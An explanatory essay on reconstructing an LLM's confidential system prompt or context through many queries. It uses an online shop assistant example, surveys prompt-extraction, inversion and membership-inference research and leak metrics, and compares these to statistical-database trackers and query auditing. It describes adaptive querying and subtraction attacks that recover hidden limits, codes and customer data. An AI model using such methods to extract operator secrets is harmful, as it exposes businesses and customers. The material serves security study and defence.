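# Whether a model can keep confidential context from being reconstructed through many queries

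## Confidential context and an attacker who may ask many questions

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies that build products on one usually put other text before the user's question, such as instructions from the developer, documents retrieved for that question, and rules about what to refuse. All the text the model receives when it produces an answer is its *context*, and the instructions that a developer places before the user's messages are the *system prompt*. Users see little of this added text, and the part that developers intend to keep from them is the *confidential context*.

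Developers usually keep system prompts confidential for commercial reasons. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out that many products run on a model anyone can use, so a competitor who obtains the prompt has most of the product. But OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) quote this warning at the start of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, their audit of 363 models.

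Confidential text can leak in two ways. In *extraction*, the model states the text, word for word or in paraphrase. In *reconstruction*, the user works it out by combining answers, even if none of them states it.

Suppose an online shop's assistant has hidden instructions to approve refunds of up to $150 and pass larger claims to staff. The instructions also contain a six-digit discount code, which the assistant accepts from customers who already have it, and a customer file with names, orders and complaints. A user who knows only that the refund limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024 can find it with ten questions, each halving the remaining range. The user first asks whether a refund of $513 would go through, and the assistant refers the claim to staff. It does the same at $257, but approves a refund of $129. Even if the assistant declines every question about its instructions,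 the user can still work out the limit, because the assistant has to apply it to do its job.

### How context reaches the answers

Software cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Its output at each step is p(x₍T+1₎ | x₁, …, x₍T₎), where x₁, …, x₍T₎ include both the hidden tokens and the user's. Labels mark which messages come from the developer and which from the user, but as Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress, these are conventions within a single stream of tokens. Models are trained to give the developer's text priority, but this training can fail. In 2023 a car dealer's sales bot accepted an offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe after a customer told it to agree with everything.

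If deleting a sentence from the hidden text would change the probability of some answer to a question, then someone who asks that question enough times will see different answer frequencies depending on whether the sentence is there. A sentence whose deletion would change no answer's probability has no effect, so the developer may as well remove it.

The trace can last surprisingly long. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token probabilities for the two versions later in the text. The probabilities of the most likely tokens soon converged, but those of unlikely tokens still differed even far from the swapped word.

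*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers, the design behind most language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. That state alone determines the next-token probabilities. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero if training starts from random weights. An engineer can still deliberately make two prompts produce the same state, for instance by giving two tokens identical representations, and the proof doesn't cover rounding numbers to fewer digits. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two different prompts produced the same state.

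Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extended the result from internal states to output probabilities, then considered what it implies for someone who sees only answers. Let s* be the hidden prompt and s a candidate, and score s by how improbable the observed answers would be under it. On average, this score equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers under s* and under s, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So only the true prompt gets the lowest average score, even if every question is unrelated to it. In principle, someone could therefore identify the discount code from conversations about shoe sizes.

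The proof's conditions are hard to meet in practice. It assumes that the attacker can get unlimited answers, sampled from the full distribution without filtering, and can run the same model to score candidate prompts. Nobody knows an exact way to search all possible prompts. The theorem rules out perfect secrecy for a prompt that affects the model's answers, but it doesn't establish whether an attacker with realistic resources could recover the prompt.

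### What the attacker can do

The ordinary attacker has only query access. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who submits crafted queries, reads the outputs and adapts. This attacker knows what kind of text the application protects, but not its contents or how any detector works. In the shop's case, the attacker is anyone with a browser who suspects that a refund limit exists.

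Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito formalized the many-query attack. The attacker sends queries a₁ to a_k to a service f that holds the prompt p, then computes a guess g = reconstruct(f(a₁), …, f(a_k)). They set k at about 100, which cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4. Only the attacker kept a record of earlier queries, because the service started afresh after each one. The record was useful because a reply presented as the system prompt may be made up. A small model trained for this purpose rated each candidate by its agreement with the others, since text that recurs across many queries is probably real.

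Their list of queries was fixed beforehand. An *adaptive attacker* chooses each query based on earlier answers, as the refund hunter did, and learns much more from the same number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested seven models in *Bits Leaked per Query* and found that attacks which only paraphrased a set list needed far more queries than adaptive ones.

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, also let the attacker hide probes among ordinary requests. They exclude collusion across accounts, which suits a detector that keeps one history per session. The exclusion is hard to defend for a shop where a new email address is enough to open a new account, because an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times the queries and a clean history on each.

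How easily an attacker can reconstruct confidential context depends heavily on what the operator lets users see. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, treat the interface as a filter between the model's full output and the user. When they removed the written reasoning and the record of tool calls, leaving only the final answer, an existing attack recovered less. Some services also return token probabilities with the text. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used those probabilities over several steps of an answer to raise exact recovery of hidden prompts from 17% to 60% in one case. Kaneko and Baldwin put the number of queries needed for a successful attack at about a thousand with answers alone, about a hundred with probabilities, and a few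 dozen with visible reasoning. Those counts pool prompt extraction with two other kinds of attack, on models that are now old, so the ratios are more informative than the counts.

### What the attacker wants

A rival shop might want the instructions word for word, but it would more likely settle for their meaning. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reflects this in its definition of prompt theft, which requires the stolen version to resemble the original and make the model answer in much the same way.

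A bargain hunter wants one particular fact, the limit or the code, and doesn't care about wording or style. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested this kind of goal in their audit. They gave each model a random 16-character code with instructions never to reveal it, and counted an attack as successful if that exact code appeared in a reply. They caution that a success shows that the model ranked a user's request above its system instruction at least once, not that it would do so consistently or would reveal text whose content is sensitive.

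Another attacker may already have a name or a document and want to know whether it is present, for example whether a particular person is in the shop's file of complaints. Confirming this may be enough to harm that person. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes such a test for systems that look up documents and put them in the context. The attacker mentions enough of the target document's subject to make the system fetch it, then asks natural-sounding questions that only this document answers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks that rebuild training data, describes testing for presence as a decision problem and rebuilding a text as a harder search problem.

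### Measuring a leak, and mismeasuring it

The strictest measure is exact match. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito counted a guess as a success only when it contained every sentence of the prompt verbatim, so one altered capital letter meant failure. They therefore added an approximate measure based on ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A guess passed if that series covered 90% of the prompt. On one set of 153 prompts, the same attack against Llama-2-chat 7B succeeded 14% of the time by the exact measure and 77% by the approximate one.

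Exact match also misses paraphrases. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), a study of leaks from AI agents, 100 of 200 labeled outputs disclosed sensitive content, and exact match caught 88 of those 100.

Overlap measures are worse, because they can give a wrong guess a high score. Li and colleagues scored two guesses at an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize coming events. They used BLEU, which counts shared runs of words (n-grams), and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words.

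| Guess | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite instruction (refuse to do it), nearly the same words | 59 | 84 | 97 |
| Same instruction, different words and format | 3 | 27 | 87 |

The reversed guess scores above 80, the threshold Kaneko and Baldwin used for success. It would also pass the 90% test, since it contains every word of the original except "should", in the same order. The danger is clearer for the shop, where a copy of the prompt that gets only the refund limit wrong, giving it as $950, scores close to 100.

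Embedding similarity was meant to capture meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the measure is the angle between the two lists. But poor reconstructions can score high. In tests by Morris and colleagues, one method reached a similarity of 90 out of 100 without recovering a single prompt exactly, and guesses by GPT-4 that shared few words with the original still scored 79. A second language model can judge the extracted text instead. *PSM* (2025) uses such a judge alongside a ROUGE-L test. The judge gives a 1 only if the extracted text fully preserves the prompt's meaning, so an attacker who extracts only the discount code gets a 0.

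None of these scores accounts for what an attacker could guess without asking a question, such as the line calling the model a helpful assistant that opens many system prompts. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that if every large collection of images contains the Mona Lisa, producing it proves nothing about a particular collection. Subtracting the success rate of the best blind guess can also mislead. Suppose half the images are the Mona Lisa and half are photographs of ordinary citizens. The blind guess almost always succeeds, so no attack can do much better, even one that recovers a citizen's photograph. Cohen and colleagues instead compare how often the attacker's output matches the real data with how often the same output matches fresh data from the same source. On this test, recovering the six-digit code in a shop's prompt counts for more than recovering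 a stock opening line, which would match other shops' prompts too.

Tests of whether someone is in the data need a similar correction, because a test that marks everyone as being in the customer file never misses a customer. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) therefore reports how many true members an attack finds while its false positive rate stays low.

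### Entropy and bits

One *bit* is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin flip. A secret with N equally likely values holds log₂ N bits. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it holds about 20 bits, and a blind guess has about a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of being right. *Entropy* extends this measure to outcomes with unequal probabilities by averaging log₂(1/p) over them, weighting each outcome by its probability p. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

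A secret's entropy depends partly on what the attacker already believes. The refund limit has 10 bits of entropy for an attacker who considers 1,024 amounts equally likely, but only 2 bits for one who is sure it is $50, $100, $150 or $200 and considers those four equally likely.

If a secret holds H bits and each answer reveals at most L, learning all of it takes at least H/L answers. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least ((1 − ε)H − 1)/L answers. At one bit per answer and a 10% failure rate, learning the discount code takes at least 17 answers.

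The number of questions an attacker needs depends on L, the number of bits each answer leaks. If the assistant will say whether the code is above 500,000, and keeps answering questions that halve the remaining range, each answer leaks one bit and 20 questions are enough. If it only accepts or rejects codes that customers type in, the first reply is almost certain to be a rejection and leaks an expected 0.00002 bits or so, and finding the code takes half a million attempts on average. If a customer persuades the assistant to state the code, one answer leaks all 20 bits. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) makes the same observation about pointed questions and adds that refusals and partial answers can also leak bits.

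The arithmetic also shows how many queries an attack can require under the theorem about unrelated questions. Suppose the attacker has narrowed the code to two candidates, and each answer about shoe sizes provides a millionth of a bit of evidence for telling them apart. The attacker would need more than six million answers to reach 99% confidence. A query limit protects a secret that leaks this slowly, but not one that the assistant can state in a sentence.

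### Why databases are a fair comparison

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed. A census office or a hospital holds records that it may not disclose, but answers questions about groups of people. Answers that look harmless separately can reveal one person's record when combined. For example, subtracting the shop's total refunds to all customers but one from its total refunds to all customers gives the amount that one customer received. In the 1970s, query techniques called trackers generalized this subtraction. A confidential prompt creates much the same situation, because the permitted answers depend on hidden data and an attacker can keep and combine them.

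A model's answers are harder to use for reconstruction than a database's because they vary from one attempt to the next and may be false. A database returns the result of a defined calculation, which an attacker can write down as an equation and solve. But a model may recite its whole prompt, whereas a sound database program asked for an average will not print the underlying records, however the request is phrased.

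The deepest difference between a database and a system prompt is in what the answers are for. A database holds many people's records, and its users want statistics that hardly depend on any one person. A curator can therefore add enough noise to mask each individual's contribution while keeping the statistics useful. This makes differential privacy, a limit on how far any one record can shift the answers, workable. A system prompt is one text, and its author wants it to shape every answer. Adding enough noise to the refund limit to conceal it would make the assistant approve the wrong refunds. The customer file is more like a database, since it holds many people's records, but customers ask the assistant about their own orders, and a useful reply depends on exactly one of those records.

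## Limits on small query sets and the trackers that defeated them, 1975–1983

A statistical database lets users ask about groups of people but not individuals. In 1970, Hoffman and Miller pointed out that a user who knows enough about someone can describe a group that contains only that person. The obvious response was to refuse to give totals for groups with very few records. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), report that many designers and users believed this would keep individual records confidential.

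A question's *query set* is the group of records that it counts or sums. In a database of n records, the operator chooses a limit k, and the system answers only if the number of records in the query set is in the range [k, n − k]. An example from Denning and colleagues, the staff of an imaginary college of mathematical sciences, shows why the rule needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Salaries are in thousands of dollars, and the last column gives political contributions in dollars.

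| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
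| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

Suppose a user wants Dodd's salary and knows that she is a female computer science professor. She is the only one, so the total salary for that group is her own, and any lower limit above one blocks the query. But the user can ask for the total salary of everybody, which is 194, and of everybody except female computer science professors, which is 179, then subtract to get Dodd's salary of 15. A lower limit alone would allow both queries, since the smaller group has eleven people. With k = 2 and an upper limit as well, the system answers only for groups of 2 to 10 people and refuses both.

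### Dodd's salary by subtraction

Jan Schlörer, a German doctor who had moved into medical computing, found a way around both limits. The summary of Schlörer's 1975 paper describes a technique, "resistant to conventional output restrictions", for retrieving complete personal records. The technique works in any system that lets users combine conditions with "and" plus either "or" or "not".

The user splits the description of the target into two parts, which for Dodd are "woman" and "computer science professor". The user asks for the total salary of women, which covers five people and comes to $90,000, and then for the total salary of women who are not computer science professors, which covers four people and comes to $75,000. Both groups are within the permitted range, and the difference between the totals is Dodd's salary, $15,000. Asking for head counts instead of salaries gives 5 − 4 =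 1, which confirms that she is the only person who fits the description.

In general, suppose a description C of one person can be split into "A and B", and let T be "A and not B". Everyone who fits A fits either C or T but not both, so any total q satisfies q(C) = q(A) − q(T). Schlörer called T a tracker because it helps the user track down further facts about the person. Denning and colleagues call it an *individual tracker* because it works for only one person.

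If A or T is too small to query, the user can add the same unrelated records to both, and these cancel in the subtraction. With k = 5, for example, the system would refuse a query about the four women who are not computer science professors. Adding the two men in statistics, who together earn 38, to both groups increases them to seven and six people, and the system permits both queries. The totals are 128 and 113, and the difference is again 15.

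Schlörer's own version used only counts, so the user had to guess a salary and test it. To test a guess of 25, the user counts the women who either are not computer science professors or earn 25. The count is four, the same as without the salary condition, so Dodd does not earn 25. With a guess of 15, the count rises to five, so she earns 15. Palme had already shown in 1974 that a user who can query totals does not need to guess.

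An individual tracker requires the user to know enough to single out the target. Someone who knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science can't tell her from Irons, the student. A test for a salary of 15 then shows that one of the two earns it, but not which.

### One tracker for the whole database

Denning and colleagues removed the need for a new tracker for each person. A *general tracker* is any description T whose query set has at least 2k and at most n − 2k records. In the staff table with k = 2, the description must match four to eight people, so "man", which matches seven, is a general tracker.

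The user first finds the total over the whole database, Q = q(T) + q(not T). Now let C be any group with fewer than k records, which the system refuses to total. The user can compute its total from

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q.

The first two terms together count each record outside C once, because it belongs either to T or to "not T", and subtracting Q removes it. They count each record in C twice, because it belongs to both "C or T" and "C or not T". Subtracting Q leaves that record counted once, so the result is the total over C.

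The system also has to answer these questions. The group "C or T" includes all of T, so it has at least 2k records. T has at most n − 2k records and C adds fewer than k, so the group has fewer than n − k and falls within the permitted range. "Not T" obeys the same size limits as T, so the same argument covers "C or not T".

The men's salaries total 104 and the women's total 90, so Q is 194. Adding female computer science professors to the men brings their total to 119. Adding them to the women leaves the total at 90, because Dodd is already among the women. The formula therefore gives Dodd's salary as 119 + 90 − 194 = 15.

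T does not depend on Dodd, so once the user has T and Q, finding the answer for any other small group takes only two more questions. The same method works for groups that are too large, because the people left out form a small group. For example, the system refuses to give the total contributions of the eleven people who are men or professors. The user can find the contribution of the one person left out, which is $10, and subtract it from the overall $1,195 to get $1,185. That person is Irons, so the calculation exposes her contribution too. The user still needs outside knowledge to link a figure to a name, but not to find the tracker.

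Nearly every database has a general tracker. Records can be sorted into classes whose members match on every attribute a query can use. Schlörer proved in 1980 that a general tracker exists if the largest class has at most n − 4k records, a result Dorothy Denning reports in her textbook *Cryptography and Data Security* (1982). Joining classes one at a time with "or" produces a group that grows from below 2k records to n. Its size can skip the range a general tracker needs, from 2k to n − 2k, only if a single class has more than n − 4k records. A database of 10,000 people with k = 10 can therefore lack a general tracker only if more than 9,960 of them are indistinguishable. The staff table meets Schlörer's condition because its largest class has two members, Cook and Knapp, and n − 4k is 4.

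Real data are far from meeting that exception. In a medical database that Schlörer examined, ten characteristics were enough to distinguish 98% of the records. Denning and colleagues observe that the variety that makes a database useful for research also provides its trackers.

A database can be unsafe even if it has no general tracker. They give the example of eight records in classes of one, one, one and five, with k = 2. A general tracker would need exactly four records, and no combination of these classes has four. But the system will give the total for the class of five, and for that class combined with any one of the single records. Subtracting the first total from the second reveals the single record's value.

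### Stricter limits and faster searches

Raising k above n/4 rules out a general tracker but doesn't stop other attacks, and at n/4 the system already refuses about half of all possible group sizes. With k = 4 in the staff table, the system allows only queries about groups of four to eight people. Two such queries show that the four mathematicians gave $900 and that the mathematicians together with Dodd gave $950, so Dodd gave $50. Denning and colleagues proved that a pair of descriptions, one group containing the other, can reveal the whole database for values of k up to n/3. Schlörer later extended the attack to values near n/2, where the system would answer only about groups of roughly half the population. Denning concluded that controls on query set size alone are "doomed to failure".

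Trackers were often easy to find. If a user knows ten characteristics of the target, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to split them when looking for an individual tracker. General trackers are even easier to find. Schlörer calculated that if all the values of each attribute are equally common, more than 99% of possible query sets are often general trackers. Denning and Schlörer also designed a systematic search. It starts with one group that is too small and one that is too large, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second, halving the gap each time. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible kinds of record. When they tried it on a medical database, one or two queries were often enough.

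### The remedies tried by 1983

The queries in a tracker attack share most of their records; the two groups of women used against Dodd, for example, have four people in common. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied a rule that refuses any query sharing more than r records with an earlier one. They assumed that every query covers exactly k records, and proved that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r queries to learn a value. If the database is small enough relative to k, the attacker can't learn a value with any number of queries.

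Limiting the overlap between groups slows attackers down but doesn't stop them. With seven people, groups of three, and at most one person shared between any two groups, an attacker can work out person 7's value in five queries. The attacker first requests the totals for persons 1, 2 and 3 and for persons 4, 5 and 6, then the totals for 1, 4 and 7, for 2, 5 and 7, and for 3, 6 and 7. The last three totals include persons 1 to 6 once each and person 7 three times, so subtracting the first two totals from their sum leaves three times person 7's value. The same method works for groups of any size k with 2k − 1 queries, provided the database has at least k² − k + 1 records. Groups of 100 require 199 queries and at least 9,901 records. The attacker must control exactly who is in each group, which Denning thought might be impractical by hand in a system that accepts descriptions but not lists of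 names.

When a system reports medians, two queries that overlap in only one record can reveal that record's value. In Denning's example, a user knows that Allen is the only woman in computer science in the class of 1980. The user asks for the median grade of a group of engineers plus Allen, then of the biologists plus Allen. Both answers are 3.4. No two students in these groups have the same grade, so the 3.4 must be Allen's, because she is the only student in both groups.

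Limits on overlap also made the database much less useful to legitimate users. A system that had published the total salary of all staff could not then publish the total for men, since every man is in both groups. The system also had to compare each new query with all the earlier ones. Denning and Schlörer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), said the method had "no practical interest". Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (1989), noted that it fails when several users pool their answers, and that for typical values of k and r the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is no real obstacle.

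Another approach was to stop users from controlling exactly which records an answer covered. *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (Denning, 1980) proposed a system that keeps each matching record with probability p and computes the answer from those records. The wording of the query determines the sample, so repeating a query word for word returns the same answer. With p = 15/16 and a group of 100 records, the typical relative error in the group's reported share of the database is about 2.6%.

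An error of that size hardly matters to a researcher, but it defeats a tracker. An error of 2.6% in a group of 100 is more than two people, and the attacker is trying to isolate one. Denning simulated 50 tracker attacks on databases of several sizes. The attackers tried to estimate how common their target's description was. Their average error was 2.2 times the true figure in a database of 100 records and 7.6 times the true figure in one of 1,000.

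The scheme was vulnerable to reworded queries. "Men over 50" and "people who are neither women nor aged 50 or under" describe the same group, but the system draws a different sample for each, and averaging many such answers removes the error. Denning estimated that for a group of 100 this takes about 100 queries at p = 15/16 and 1,500 at p = 1/2. She thought that was enough to defeat someone working by hand, but warned that a computer might generate the queries automatically. The scheme also still needed a minimum group size. When a group is small and p is high, the sample probably includes every record, which makes the answer exact. When p is low, honest users get poor figures, with a typical error of 33% for nine records at p = 1/2. A later analysis, *Microdata disclosure limitation in statistical databases*, found that neither size limits nor random samples gave adequate security alone,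 then examined the two together.

A simpler defense was rounding. A system might report every count to the nearest five and always give the same answer to the same question, so that averaging repeated answers reveals nothing more. But an attacker who can add records can undo the rounding. If a total of 73 appears as 70 when rounded to the nearest ten, the attacker adds records worth 1 each until the answer changes to 80. This happens after two additions, when the true total reaches 75, so the original total was 73. Rounding also makes tables inconsistent. In an example from Denning and Schlörer, the rounded counts in one column add up to 35, but the column's rounded total is 40.

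One remedy did prevent users from isolating anyone. The operator divides the records into fixed blocks of at least two people and answers queries only about whole blocks or combinations of them, so adding and subtracting answers can never split a block. However, users can't ask about groups that cut across the blocks, which rules out many ordinary questions. When people join or leave the database, the operator also has to rearrange the blocks without exposing anyone through the change.

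By 1983 Denning and Schlörer were more hopeful than researchers in the 1970s had been. They thought that a simple limit on query-set size, a cap on how finely a query could divide the population, and a little noise would together protect many applications with acceptable drawbacks. Users would have to give up exact answers, but Denning and colleagues had already argued that a system can't provide both complete secrecy and exact statistics for any group a user chooses.

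### Two permitted answers

Denning and Schlörer call a control *memoryless* if it decides on each query without keeping a record of earlier ones. The limit k is memoryless, which is why trackers defeat it. Neither the total salary for women nor the total for women who are not computer science professors reveals anyone's salary, but subtracting the second from the first gives Dodd's, and a rule that examines one answer at a time never computes that difference.

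The online shop's assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop lets its regional managers ask for refund totals but has told the assistant never to give a total for fewer than ten customers. A manager asks for the total refunded to all 41 customers in Denver, and the assistant answers $3,180. The manager then asks for the total for the 40 Denver customers who have never complained, and the assistant answers $3,095. The rule allows both answers, and a filter that checks each reply before it goes out would find no name or individual amount in either. But the manager can subtract the second total from the first and learn that the one customer who complained received $85.

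The refund limit is just as exposed, although it isn't a total. An approval at $150 and a referral to staff at $151 reveal the limit only in combination. To prevent this, the shop would have to consider the first reply before giving the second, an approach database researchers tried next. In *Inference Control*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson writes that developers of modern privacy systems often don't know the research of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and repeat many mistakes that date from the 1960s.

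## Refusing dangerous queries, and what refusals give away, 1982–2006

In *query auditing*, a database keeps a record of its answers, and a program called the auditor refuses any new query that, combined with those answers, would reveal somebody's value. For example, after reporting the total salary of the women in Denning's staff table, the auditor refuses to release the total for the women who are not computer science professors, because subtracting it from the first total would give Dodd's salary.

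Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* calls this *online* auditing. *Offline* auditing searches past queries and answers for a disclosure that has already happened. *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database*, by Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues, describes an offline system that logs every query. An investigator specifies sensitive data, and the system returns the queries that accessed it. A hospital can discipline an employee whose query turns up in such a search, but a shop can do little about an anonymous customer who has already learned the secret.

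### Sums as equations

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, found a compact way to store the history of sum queries. They write each query as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each person in the total. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, give an example of four students with scores of 82, 75, 71 and 83. The first and fourth live in New York, so their total of 165 has the row (1, 0, 0, 1). The first, third and fourth study computer science, so their total of 236 has the row (1, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the New York row from the computer science row leaves (0, 0, 1, 0), and subtracting the totals leaves 71, the third student's score.

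A user can scale the answers, then add or subtract them. If the scores could be any real numbers, the user can work out somebody's score only when some combination of the rows has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The auditor therefore adds the new query's row to the earlier ones, simplifies them like simultaneous equations, and refuses the query if such a row appears. This test blocks every tracker that works by adding and subtracting totals.

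The auditor doesn't need to store a row that it can build from earlier rows, so the history for a database of n people never needs more than n rows. Adam and Wortmann report that checking a query takes time proportional to n² at most, which they thought suited small databases.

The test protects only exact values. The two students in the staff table, Irons and Lord, earn $6,000 between them. The auditor would release that total because it doesn't reveal either exact salary, but the total does show that neither student earns more than $6,000. Lord can also subtract his own salary from the total to get Irons's. The auditor would withhold the total to prevent this only if the operator had entered Lord's salary as something he already knows.

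Early answers also limit which later queries the auditor can answer. Once the auditor releases the total for all women, it can never release the total for women who are not computer science professors, even if researchers need that figure more. Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that choosing which queries to answer so as to release the most information is NP-complete, so no known method does this quickly in every case.

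Changes to the data also make auditing harder. A user who asks for the men's average score before and after a man joins can work out the newcomer's score. When somebody leaves, the auditor can't simply delete that person's column, because old answers still involve their value. If an old total covered two people and one has left, deleting the column leaves a single 1 in that total's row, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the other person's value is exposed. In other cases the deletion hides a real disclosure. Chin's method therefore keeps the columns of people who have left, so the history of a small but busy database can grow without limit. Shieh and Lin showed that the auditor can safely delete a person's column once everyone connected to that person through shared queries has also left.

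### Yes-or-no secrets

Suppose the secrets are whether each of four customers has complained, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A user asks for three counts and learns that

x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1, x + z = 1.

The equations containing z make x and y equal, since each is 1 − z. Replacing y with x in the remaining equation gives 2x + w = 1. If the values could be any real numbers, x could be anything; for example, x = 0.3 gives y = 0.3, z = 0.7 and w = 0.4. The row test would therefore allow all three queries. But if every value is 0 or 1, x can't be 1, because w would then have to be −1. So x and y are 0, z and w are 1, and the user knows who complained.

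Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) studied how hard it is to catch such cases in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*. The auditor must decide whether any bit takes the same value in every assignment of zeros and ones that fits the answers. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) report in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* that Kleinberg and colleagues proved this problem coNP-complete.

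A problem belongs to the class coNP if, whenever the answer is no, some short piece of evidence proves it. Here "no" means that nobody's bit is exposed. The evidence is two assignments for each customer that both fit all the counts, one in which the customer complained and one in which they did not. A problem is *coNP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in coNP, and *coNP-complete* if it also belongs to coNP. Most computer scientists believe that no coNP-hard problem has a fast method. Trying every assignment soon becomes impractical, since 40 customers have about a trillion possible assignments and each extra customer doubles the number.

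Counts are this hard to audit because, as Jonsson and Krokhin's analysis shows, combinations of them can express any logical condition on bits. One standard hard problem is deciding whether a puzzle has a solution when every clue says that at least one of three bits has a stated value. If every clue also ends with "or u is 1", where u is a new bit, then setting u to 1 satisfies them all, so u is fixed exactly when the original puzzle has no solution. An auditor that could always tell whether a set of counts fixes u could therefore tell whether any such puzzle is solvable.

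The theorem makes it unlikely that any auditor can be fast, exact and able to handle every set of counts, but it does not rule out auditors that give up one of these properties. Kleinberg and colleagues found a fast, exact method for counts over ranges of one attribute, such as customers aged 30 to 40. The problem becomes hard again for ranges over two attributes, such as age and income.

They also proposed a fast auditor for general counts that keeps the data safe. Shmatikov explains that it requires every bit to have a partner with the opposite value that appears in exactly the same queries. If Ann complained and Bob did not, and every answered query included both of them or neither, then swapping their values would leave all the answers unchanged, so the answers can't reveal which of them complained. The auditor refuses any question that would separate Ann from her only partner, including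 many that would have been harmless.

### When the refusal is the answer

To find a partner for Ann, the auditor has to look at who complained. Shmatikov explains why looking is useful when the data are yes-or-no. The count for any group might equal the group's size, which would reveal that everyone in it complained, so an auditor that refused every query whose answer *could* expose somebody would not answer even the first query. An auditor that checks the real data can answer whenever the actual count is harmless.

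But then the auditor's refusals depend on the secret. Suppose a user asks how many of two customers complained. An answer of 0 or 2 would reveal whether each one complained, so the auditor answers only if the count is 1. If it refuses, the user learns that either both complained or neither did.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in *Denials leak information* (2014, the journal version of work first presented in 2005) that this problem affects auditing in general. A method that correctly checks a finished list of answers can fail when the auditor uses it to decide on queries one at a time, because it ignores what the refusals reveal.

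In one of the two examples from Nissim in Shmatikov's slides, a user asks for the sum of three real numbers and learns that it is 15, then asks for the largest of them, and the auditor refuses. The largest can't be below 5, because the three numbers add up to 15. If it were above 5, say 7, the user couldn't tell which number was 7 or what the other two were, so the auditor would have answered. If it were exactly 5, all three numbers would have to be 5, so the auditor would refuse. The user can therefore work out from the refusal that all three numbers are 5, which is also what an answer would have revealed.

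In the other example, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from narrowing any of them to a range of width 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two values, and the auditor refuses. It refuses only if the sum is at most 1 or at least 199, so the user learns that both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third values. The auditor doesn't take its earlier refusal into account, so it treats this query as safe and answers 50. The second value therefore can't be 99 or more, so the first two must both be between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. Together, the refusal and the answer narrow all three values to ranges of width 1.

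### Refusals that the user can predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues solved this by making refusals predictable. An auditor is *simulatable* if another program can reproduce its decisions given only the new query and the earlier queries and answers. Users already have that information, so they could run the program themselves and know before asking whether the auditor would refuse. They therefore learn nothing new about the data from a refusal.

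A simulatable auditor checks every set of data that fits the earlier answers, and refuses if the new answer would expose somebody in any of them. After giving the sum of 15, it must always refuse to give the maximum of the three numbers, because they might all be 5. It refuses even if they are 1, 4 and 10, when answering 10 would expose nobody. Three real numbers that add up to 15 are hardly ever all equal, so nearly all these refusals are unnecessary. The auditor makes them so that the rare necessary refusal looks the same as the others.

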